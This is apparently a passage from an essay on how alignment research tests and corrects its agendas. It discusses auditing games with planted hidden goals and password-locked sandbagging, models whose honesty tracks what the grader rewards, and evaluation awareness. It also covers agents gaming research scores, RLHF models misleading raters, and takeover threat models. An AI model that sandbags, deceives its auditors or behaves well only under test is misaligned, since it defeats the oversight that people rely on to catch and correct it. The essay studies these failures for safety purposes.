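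The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they cannot represent everyone who works on alignment. They also estimated the risk of catastrophe, not whether a particular research agenda will work. A question about an agenda can be narrower and easier to test. An agenda's supporters and critics could agree in advance on a few experiments and write down how much each result would change their views. The supporters would then find it harder to explain away a bad result, or to falsely remember two years later that they had expected it.

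## Experiments on AI systems: how much feedback alignment research can get safely

Agreeing on an experiment in advance helps only if researchers can safely run one that distinguishes a sound agenda from a mistaken one. Car makers can test for safety fairly well. Their crash tests show roughly what would happen in a real crash, and drivers try new cars on quiet roads, where a steering fault will probably show up. If a fault gets through, a few people have accidents and the maker recalls the cars. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like this and uses four comparisons to explain why it isn't.

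If developers change how they train an AI system and then catch it deceiving people less often, the change may have made it more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when they would catch it. Cycling officials faced a similar difficulty with Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while they disqualified many of his rivals for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career.

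An AI system might behave well only while people can shut it down, much as two of King Lear's daughters flatter him until he hands them his kingdom, then show their contempt once he has no power over them. Volkswagen programmed engines to limit their emissions only during laboratory tests, and Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out partly by testing cars on the road. The equivalent test for an AI system would involve giving it a real chance to take control, which nobody can do safely.

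His other two comparisons concern systems that do not exist yet. He says that studying weak systems to learn about strong ones is like studying human medicine only in mice, and that planning for systems far beyond human ability is like planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. The first problem has eased since he wrote, because researchers can now study deception in existing models, but they still have to guess about much stronger ones.

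A system can also pass a test and become dangerous later without having hidden anything. Suppose a developer wanted to keep a system from ever working out that the Earth is round. Training it on flat-earth writing might be enough while it was weak. A stronger system would learn about shadows, maps and trigonometry for other reasons, and could eventually infer the Earth's shape from them. Earlier tests would not have found the belief, because the system did not have it yet. If deceiving people is sometimes an effective way to finish a task, a capable system may discover that in the same way.

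### Direct feedback and safe feedback

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish endangers nobody, but the result may not carry over to people.

In some fields, developers can move gradually from safe tests to riskier ones that give more direct feedback. Someone training an AI system to make money could start with a virtual trading account, move on to a real one and finally let the system try to raise the value of a whole company. Even a reckless developer could probably learn from several mistakes along the way. Alignment may have no such intermediate tests. Releasing a misaligned superintelligence would give direct feedback, but nobody could correct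 the system after the resulting catastrophe. Asking people whether a piece of alignment research looks good is safe, but a system trained on their answers may learn only to produce research that looks good.

Griffin, who wrote the note for colleagues on UK AISI's alignment team, thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a clear number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science tests hypotheses with experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people think and argue but can't look up the answer.

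Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science. It even has advantages over biology or physics, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and can run experiments at computer speed. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

A single agenda can include both conceptual and experimental work. Carlsmith counts Irving and colleagues' original proposal for debate as conceptual, and experiments such as those of Carro and colleagues have since tested parts of it. Whether debate will still work for systems far more capable than their judges is still largely a matter of argument. A supporter who is too sure of how debate affects today's models may discover her mistake within months. Her overconfidence about future systems could last much longer, and her experimental successes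 may even increase it.

Carlsmith suggests ways to narrow this gap. For example, experimenters could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the system's help, using a method such as debate. The physicists would be judging work beyond their expertise, as people would with a very capable system, but the experimenters would know the right answer.

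### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Experimenters can also create a known answer by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. In one such auditing game in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of doing whatever the automated judges used in training would rate highly, and trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

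This result may slightly overstate how well the teams could audit a model. Marks (2025) notes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that the experimenters had trained the model on documents that more or less stated its goal. An auditor who found one of these documents, or got the model to repeat its contents, would immediately know most of what there was to find. The game also included no sound models, so it could not show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

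*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that were not sandbagging (concealing an ability during a test), and its auditors did much worse. One team at UK AISI prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the experimenters confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives.

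A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly accused all three sound models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, though five models is a small sample.

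The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of the test restored a sandbagger's full performance, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Developers could still use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models are doing it. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a model that underperforms for strategic reasons of its own.

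The auditors had to state a credence for each model, so they also learned how far to trust their own judgement, which alignment researchers can rarely do. After the game, the two teams worked together on other methods, and some looked promising. By then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won with those methods.

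People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent do the auditing. They trained 56 versions of a model, four for each of 14 planted flaws. In each audit, the agent questioned one version, then made ten guesses about its flaw, and succeeded if any guess was right. It audited each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

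When the agent could only chat with the models, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. Another tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only praise but treated everyone else normally, a flaw that ordinary conversation rarely exposed. The tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to check. The agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

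Success depended heavily on how the experimenters planted and concealed the flaw. The best tool found 86.6% of flaws in models that had learned them from documents describing them and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. In the hardest group, where models had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested the best tool only on the easier group could have become very confident in it without ignoring any of her evidence.

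Other audits fit this pattern. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging either of two sound ones. Those three models had not been trained in concealment.

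These experiments show that researchers can get frequent, safe and accurate feedback on whether an auditing method finds planted flaws. Flaws that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think planting a flaw may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. Taylor and colleagues point out that their first team was trying to fool the auditors, which could make its models harder to detect than models that sandbag by accident.

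### Whether auditing should have a score

Marks proposes that researchers who work on auditing aim to build tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. Researchers who design training algorithms already have widely accepted scores, so they can tell whether an idea is working. Alignment researchers mostly cannot, and Marks thinks this makes them defer to a few prominent people, who may be wrong and disagree with one another. A reliable score would make those people's confidence matter less.

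In a reply to Marks, the researcher Richard Ngo calls a science organised around improving numbers an oxymoron. He argues that great advances come from new ways of thinking that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Before Darwin, for example, it would have been very hard to specify which open problems in biology a theory of evolution should solve. Ngo would rather have junior researchers try to understand misalignment than optimise a measure that someone else designed. Marks answers that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Both accept that using a bad measure is worse than using none.

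Results from AuditBench, which appeared about six months later, give each of them some support. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools uncovered useful evidence but did not help the agent reach the right answer. Researchers could easily have missed this without a common test. But if the benchmark had contained only the easier models, people could have spent years improving tools that fail on the harder ones.

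Marks shares part of this worry and says it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from planted flaws. He suggests also testing whether agents can find problems that were discovered only after a model's release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. But this test could include only problems that developers had already discovered some other way, so it would still leave out any flaw that everyone had missed.

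If most of the field adopted one score, someone would have to keep asking whether it measured the right thing, even while colleagues reported steady improvement. She could do this without overrating her own agenda, because she would only need to understand that a rising score can't settle that question.

### Models that respond to the test

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model behave identically, so good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and developers can't use it to tell which kind they have trained.

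Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

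The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the documents therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version's honesty seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

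These were intermediate versions of a model without safety training, so the numbers don't describe any product. On a set of coding tasks, the late version also tended to side with the grader more than the early one, but the strength of the trend varied by task. The experiment still suggests that more training can make ordinary tests less informative. The same test might be fairly accurate for an early version and much less accurate for its successor.

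Højmark and colleagues used documents partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users because it expected the graders to reward that choice, and an examiner who saw only the answer would have marked it correct.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, causes the same problem more generally. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will probably get good results even if it would behave badly in ordinary use.

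An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a new model misbehaves far less often in tests than its predecessor did. If a safer model would show such a large fall 90% of the time, and a model that was no safer in ordinary use would show it only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 18, and a researcher who began at even odds should become about 95% confident that the new model is safer. If recognising tests raised the 5% to 60%, the ratio would be 1.5 and her confidence should reach only 60%. A researcher who is already sure that her training method works is likely to use the 5% figure when she should use 60%.

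### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now run far more alignment experiments than people can. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% with only the weak teacher's help, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

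Left to choose their own directions, the agents soon crowded around a few ideas. When the researchers assigned each one a different, loosely described direction, the agents kept exploring a wider range, improved faster and reached a higher final score. The assignments produced this diversity without any agent having to overrate its own approach. But diversity may not always matter. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* later found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they did. In that experiment, giving an agent a human researcher's idea to start from didn't help either.

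Wen and colleagues' agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In one set of mathematics questions, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They then tested two of the agents' better ideas on new kinds of data. One worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

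Someone who saw only the 0.97 score would have become far too confident in these methods. The researchers could correct that impression within the same project because they had other data with known answers. Automation gave them more frequent feedback without making it much less informative.

Chen and colleagues applied the approach to ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. For all ten, the agents' leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before learning the result and could not revise it afterwards, which made it harder to explain away a failure. A monitor approved the code, and a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat the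 best of those ideas on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, though, because only they could keep revising their methods.

Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to problems that are hard to measure. Such problems are central to the argument of Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Developers will eventually need an overall estimate of whether a new system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. To produce it, somebody must judge how much each experiment reveals about that system and how to combine the results, and neither judgement can be checked against a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly overconfident even if every agent involved was trying to help.

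One reason is that agents learn from human approval, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers accept every sound paper and 20% of flawed ones. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a reader who began at even odds should be 83% confident that an accepted paper is sound. If training taught the agents to produce flawed papers that reviewers accept 80% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the reader should be only 56% confident. This could happen without the reviewers becoming less careful, and they might not notice the change.

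The agents may also make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe, but all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers can be misleading. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share the training that shaped their judgement. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the error, but in alignment, developers might release a dangerous system first.

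Carlsmith gives a reason for more optimism, which is that agents good at empirical work could run huge numbers of experiments on the methods people use to check research, including conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues propose some experiments of this kind. In one, a team would hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers with AI assistance could find them. This would be an auditing game with research in place of models, and researchers would again have a known answer to check the results against.

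Whether automation produces more decisive evidence or just more evidence therefore depends on what the agents study. For questions with an answer key, they could produce enough results to correct even an overconfident researcher quickly, as long as the results did not share a flaw. If the agents all optimise the same doubtful measure, the extra results could make her more certain of her mistake.

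Wen and colleagues expect people to spend less time proposing and testing ideas and more time designing the measures that agents optimise. Overconfidence in a measure could then do more damage than overconfidence in a method, because an error in the measure would affect every method the agents produced. A laboratory could guard against this by assigning some agents to look for cases where the score improves but the model's behaviour does not. It would be safer still if someone other than the measure's designer supervised these agents.

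## The record: how long alignment agendas took to change course

Several alignment teams have published both their initial hopes for an agenda and their assessment of it years later. These documents show roughly when a team changed its mind and why. Four agendas that began between 2017 and 2023 have records good enough to compare.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

Gradient descent produces almost all modern AI systems by making many small adjustments to the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. These systems are capable, but their workings are very hard to understand. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, began looking for a different method, one that would produce capable systems people could understand from the start.

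In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its director Nate Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of the team hoped it might eventually open a way to attack every basic alignment problem. Soares admitted that the case for the work consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. He was excited by results that brought "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

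Outsiders could not check whether this was happening, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private. It feared that some might help other people build more capable AI, and its researchers found that they thought more freely in private. MIRI expected the policy to reduce scientific feedback and make fundraising harder. It acknowledged in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) that some donors lacked the data to compare it with other places to give.

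In remarks published with MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal, Soares said that progress had been slower than he expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress" (MIRI 2019). He said he felt less confused each week and expected exciting results reasonably soon. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. No experiment had refuted the theory. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought highly capable AI might arrive.

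The correction took nearly four years. During the last of them, the team relied on feeling less confused each week, which could hardly have alerted it to a problem because researchers on a hopeless path may feel the same way. If they would have that feeling 75% of the time, and researchers on a sound path 90% of the time, its likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The lack of results was stronger evidence. Soares had publicly said he expected results sooner, which made it harder to treat their absence as normal.

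MIRI's confidence kept an unusual idea alive, which is a benefit claimed for overconfident researchers. But as with the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, the field learned little from the attempt. Most of the technical details stayed private, and even the people who knew them could not say why the project failed. MIRI's better-known public work from those years, such as new mathematical models of agents, came from research that ran alongside the project.

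The failure did not make MIRI's leaders more hopeful about other people's agendas either. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they supported the 2017 work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, then made policy their priority. Alignment research is now a fairly small part of MIRI's work, according to its *Research* page. The institute's main aim is to persuade governments to halt the development of increasingly general AI.

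### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal state at each step of processing text is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then approximately reconstructs the original from it. Researchers hoped that each entry in the longer list, called a feature, would stand for one concept, so that they could see which concepts a model was using and perhaps notice when it was deceiving someone.

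The method became popular after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, made scaling the method to larger models one of its two main goals. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the original numbers from a given number of features.

The scores improved, but perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and the team didn't know how much error was acceptable. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that in the first six months the team had not learned much "either way" about whether the method could make a model's internal state readable. Better scores could be expected whether or not the features were useful, so the improvement was almost no evidence of usefulness (its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

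The team learned more when it used the autoencoders for a task that other people cared about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They expected a detector that used only a few readable features to depend less on accidental patterns in that data, and so to work better on new tricks. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the original numbers.

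The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples. With about twenty features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The features helped the team find misleading quirks in its data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Correcting these may have helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

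Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other projects were finding the same thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the apparent successes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how their promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong competing method. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

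In March 2025, nearly 18 months after Anthropic's paper, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving lower priority to basic research on autoencoders. They also suspected the field had invested too much in it. The people who found the evidence against the method had badly wanted it to succeed. This suggests that enthusiastic researchers can still change course if they choose a test their method can fail, although these researchers might have chosen that test a year earlier.

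Evidence against the most ambitious hopes has continued to accumulate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from this artificial data, but the failure is hard to dismiss because the correct answers were known.

None of this shows that researchers should stop trying to understand models fully. Google DeepMind still calls that effort "one bet among several" and says more time and investment might make it work. Autoencoders have also helped people discover things they did not know to look for, including a hidden goal in an auditing game. Smith and colleagues point out that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

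Critics of the team's new approach think its tests could also mislead researchers. Under this approach, researchers choose a practical task and start with the simplest method that might solve it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a method for understanding a model then has to compete with simpler tools that aren't designed to explain it, so researchers end up keeping whatever scores well, even if it explains little.

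This objection has some merit, since autoencoders might lose to linear probes today and still lead to something better. But the old measure of progress is still inadequate, because it could not have shown whether they would. As a compromise, Google DeepMind suggests letting researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period and then making them test a prediction. If that period is as short as the two weeks the team aims for, though, researchers would usually abandon an idea that needs years of development.

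### Debate

The debate agenda began in May 2018 with the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false argument that an honest opponent could not refute would count against that claim. In December 2020, two of the agenda's supporters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, described such an argument in a post titled *Debate update*. Barnes and Christiano, then at OpenAI, had been studying debates between people, and they called the difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem.

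For example, suppose one debater gives a hundred-step argument that a bridge is safe. Her opponent has good reason to think it will fall, so he knows that at least one step is wrong, but he can't tell which. Each step looks about 99% likely to be right, so whichever one he attacks will probably survive. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Asking the dishonest debater where the error is wouldn't help, because she may not know either.

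This was a serious problem for the original rules, but it left open whether other rules would work. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed new rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first system must then challenge a particular estimate, so it gains less from hiding an error among many steps. The paper proves that an honest system can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that tiny changes in the estimates for the smaller claims would not change the main conclusion. Some important questions may not meet that condition.

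Supporters therefore took two years and seven months to describe the problem, and another four and a half years passed before this repair. Someone could keep an agenda going forever by adding new rules for each difficulty, but these supporters stated the problem precisely and offered a proof with an explicit condition, which gives critics something specific to challenge. The agenda is still active. The mixed results from human and AI judges and the first evidence on reward hacking both date from 2026.

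### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then rewards the system for outputs that the second model rates highly. The method is meant to teach goals that nobody can write down precisely, such as giving a helpful answer.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who worked on the method from 2017, recalled that when he began, he thought it "reasonably likely that it wouldn't really work". Similar techniques had taken years to become reliable. But agents trained with the method learned to play Atari games, where researchers could use the game's own score as an independent check, and others could reproduce the result.

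The method then worked on summarizing text, a task with no such score. In 2022 OpenAI used it, with about 50,000 human comparisons, to train InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. According to Leike, this improved people's ratings as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have, and he would have been amazed by an improvement equivalent to making it five times larger.

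Leike's experience weakens the case for overconfidence, because he spent years on an approach he thought might well fail. But he wrote this account after the method had succeeded, and early doubt makes a success look more impressive, so his memory may not be perfectly reliable. He also got encouraging results fairly soon, so his experience is weak evidence about slower agendas.

Leike himself says the success is weaker evidence about more capable systems. He compares current models to a game's easy mode and warns that a team that wins there may still lose on hard mode. He expected models to eventually learn to fool the people who rate them. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues found something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on human feedback made their models better at persuading people that an answer was right but no better at the task, and people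 accepted more wrong answers.

Leike's team had already planned for this by giving human raters help from AI. Developers still use human feedback, but they combine it with automated graders and other kinds of training. The method's supporters have added to it while still assuming that somebody or something can recognise good behaviour, so there is no single date on which they changed course.

### The four agendas compared

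| | MIRI's new foundations | Sparse autoencoders | Debate | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2017 | October 2023 | May 2018 | 2017 |
| Opening claim or hope | People can build capable AI that they understand from the start | Readable features will reveal what a model is thinking about | It is harder to lie than to refute a lie | Comparisons can teach goals that nobody can write down |
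| What could count against it | Years without important results | Simpler tools that work better | False arguments that an honest debater cannot refute | Training that fails, or models that fool their raters |
| What did | Progress too slow for the deadline | Linear probes detected harmful requests better | Obfuscated arguments | Models won approval for more wrong answers |
| Who found it | MIRI's own leaders | Researchers who had hoped it would work | Supporters at OpenAI | A separate research team, after Leike had predicted it |
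| Time to a change | Nearly 4 years | Nearly 18 months | 2 years 7 months to describe the problem, then 4 years 6 months to this repair | No single date |
| What it left | Little public technical work | A tool for exploring models, and better tests | New rules with a proof, and continuing experiments | A standard training method |

These times measure different kinds of change, since MIRI stopped pursuing its agenda, Google DeepMind changed its priorities and debate's supporters repaired their proposal. None of them regularly published credences, so we cannot tell from the record how overconfident anyone was. The record does fit the formula for correction time in one respect, since Google DeepMind's team changed course soon after it found an informative test, even though it had spent much of the previous year on the method.

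### How far AI moved in the meantime

A delay of 18 months matters more when the systems under study are changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

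At that rate, the length of the tasks models can manage doubles five times in 18 months. If models could manage one-hour tasks when researchers committed to a mistaken agenda, they could manage 32-hour tasks by the time the researchers changed course 18 months later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, at which models would have gone from one-hour tasks to only about six-hour tasks over the same delay. A delay as long as MIRI's would now contain at least twelve doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take about two years of full-time work, although nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

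Task length is only a rough guide to danger. A model that can spend a week writing software may be harmless if it has no destructive goals and no access to anything important, while another might do serious harm in a minute by deleting the wrong files. The tasks are also mostly software and reasoning problems, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says it is unclear how progress on them corresponds to real-world effects.

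The task lengths are uncertain because, in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower a model's score by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the comparison with correction times is more reliable than any claim about what a particular model can do.

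AI agents could also shorten correction times by running more experiments, but more experiments would not have helped Google DeepMind's team while it was using a measure it could not interpret. The team needed someone to choose a better test, and models still seem weak at that. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If this weakness lasts, AI may speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than the discovery that an alignment agenda is mistaken.

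### Who checks the work, and which mistakes get a date

Supporters found the main problem in three of the four agendas. This reflects well on them, but a field should not have to rely on an agenda's supporters to find its problems. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for independent verification as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

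None of the ten papers had such verification, but with so small a sample, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and the full study will use at least 30 papers and a second coder. The method probably undercounts verification, because a paper cannot cite a replication published later. Still, readers of a new alignment result will usually have only its authors' word for it. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks, so their authors were open about at least some of their doubts.

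Even outsiders who want to check an agenda may publish only interesting results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) says there were surprisingly few negative results on the method before its own. Two of its authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on the Google DeepMind team that changed course a month later. The two sets of results came from different experiments, but they were less independent than results from two unconnected teams would have been.

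The record is also biased towards agendas that somebody could correct. For example, ten mistaken agendas might begin in the same year. Three change course after two, three and four years, and the other seven are still running after ten. A historian who looks only at dated corrections will find that correction took three years on average, although most of the agendas have lasted at least ten. Those seven may include the agendas whose claims are hardest to test, and from outside they look just like sound agendas that need more time.

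This makes 18 months a poor estimate of how long a typical mistake lasts. MIRI's case is probably more like the agendas that worry sceptics, because hardly anyone outside MIRI could test its agenda. We know when MIRI changed course only because its leaders were unusually frank. A less candid group could have moved its staff to other projects without announcing anything.

The record could also be biased in the other direction, since a change of course may be a mistake. Soares still had some hope in the theory behind MIRI's project, and autoencoders may yet become the tool their inventors wanted.

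### Whether one slow team does much harm

How long one team takes to change course arguably matters little, as long as others keep working on something else. MIRI, the best example, employed about twenty researchers and spent around $7 million in 2020, and nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind had to wait for it before working on debate or human feedback. If its idea had a small chance of solving a large problem, it was reasonable to spend four years on it, even though the attempt failed.

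The reply is weaker for sparse autoencoders, because so many teams worked on them at once. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes performed and thought that developers could already use them as monitors for unsafe behaviour that need little compute. The field might have learned this sooner if more people had worked on simple methods. Extra teams did little to protect against error while they all accepted the same measure of success, since that measure could improve without showing whether the method was useful.

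The number of people who rely on an agenda matters, as well as the number who study it. No developer built its products on MIRI's new foundations, so giving them up disrupted little outside the institute. But developers use human feedback to train the systems they release. If this method has a serious flaw, another team's better idea will protect people only after developers notice the flaw and change their training.

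## Released AI systems: whether deployment reveals errors in time

Developers often discover a flaw only after releasing a system. Some plan for this through iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and using what goes wrong with each to improve the next. If this approach works, a researcher's mistake will show up in use however confident she was in her method, and her employer will have a strong reason to fix it.

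Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give reasons to expect deployment to reveal errors in time. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had huge effects but took time to spread. In their view, organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it, long before anyone put such a robot in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well only until it has power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

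*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar case. It argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can catch misaligned models and fix them, so safeguards for doing this should be a top priority. The title compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The essay proposes the strategy for early versions of artificial general intelligence, not for systems far beyond human ability.

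Overconfidence would do little harm if good safeguards caught errors in time. But a researcher who is certain of her training method may think building them is a waste of money.

### The first attempt that has to succeed

In *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that bumpers will not be enough for a system able to overpower people. Developers can learn from any number of weaker systems, but what they learn must work the first time they apply it to such a system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He complains that critics keep misreading this as a claim that earlier experiments teach nothing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that it would be possible to overcome every difficulty he discussed with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

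One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The engineers had foreseen that they would need to fix mistakes from Earth, but this mistake left the lander unable to receive corrections, and they never regained contact. A misaligned system that could resist retraining might defeat a developer's safeguards in the same way.

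Yudkowsky also shares Karnofsky's worry that a system might behave well only while people can stop it. He compares safe tests to lending a man ten dollars to find out whether he would steal a billion.

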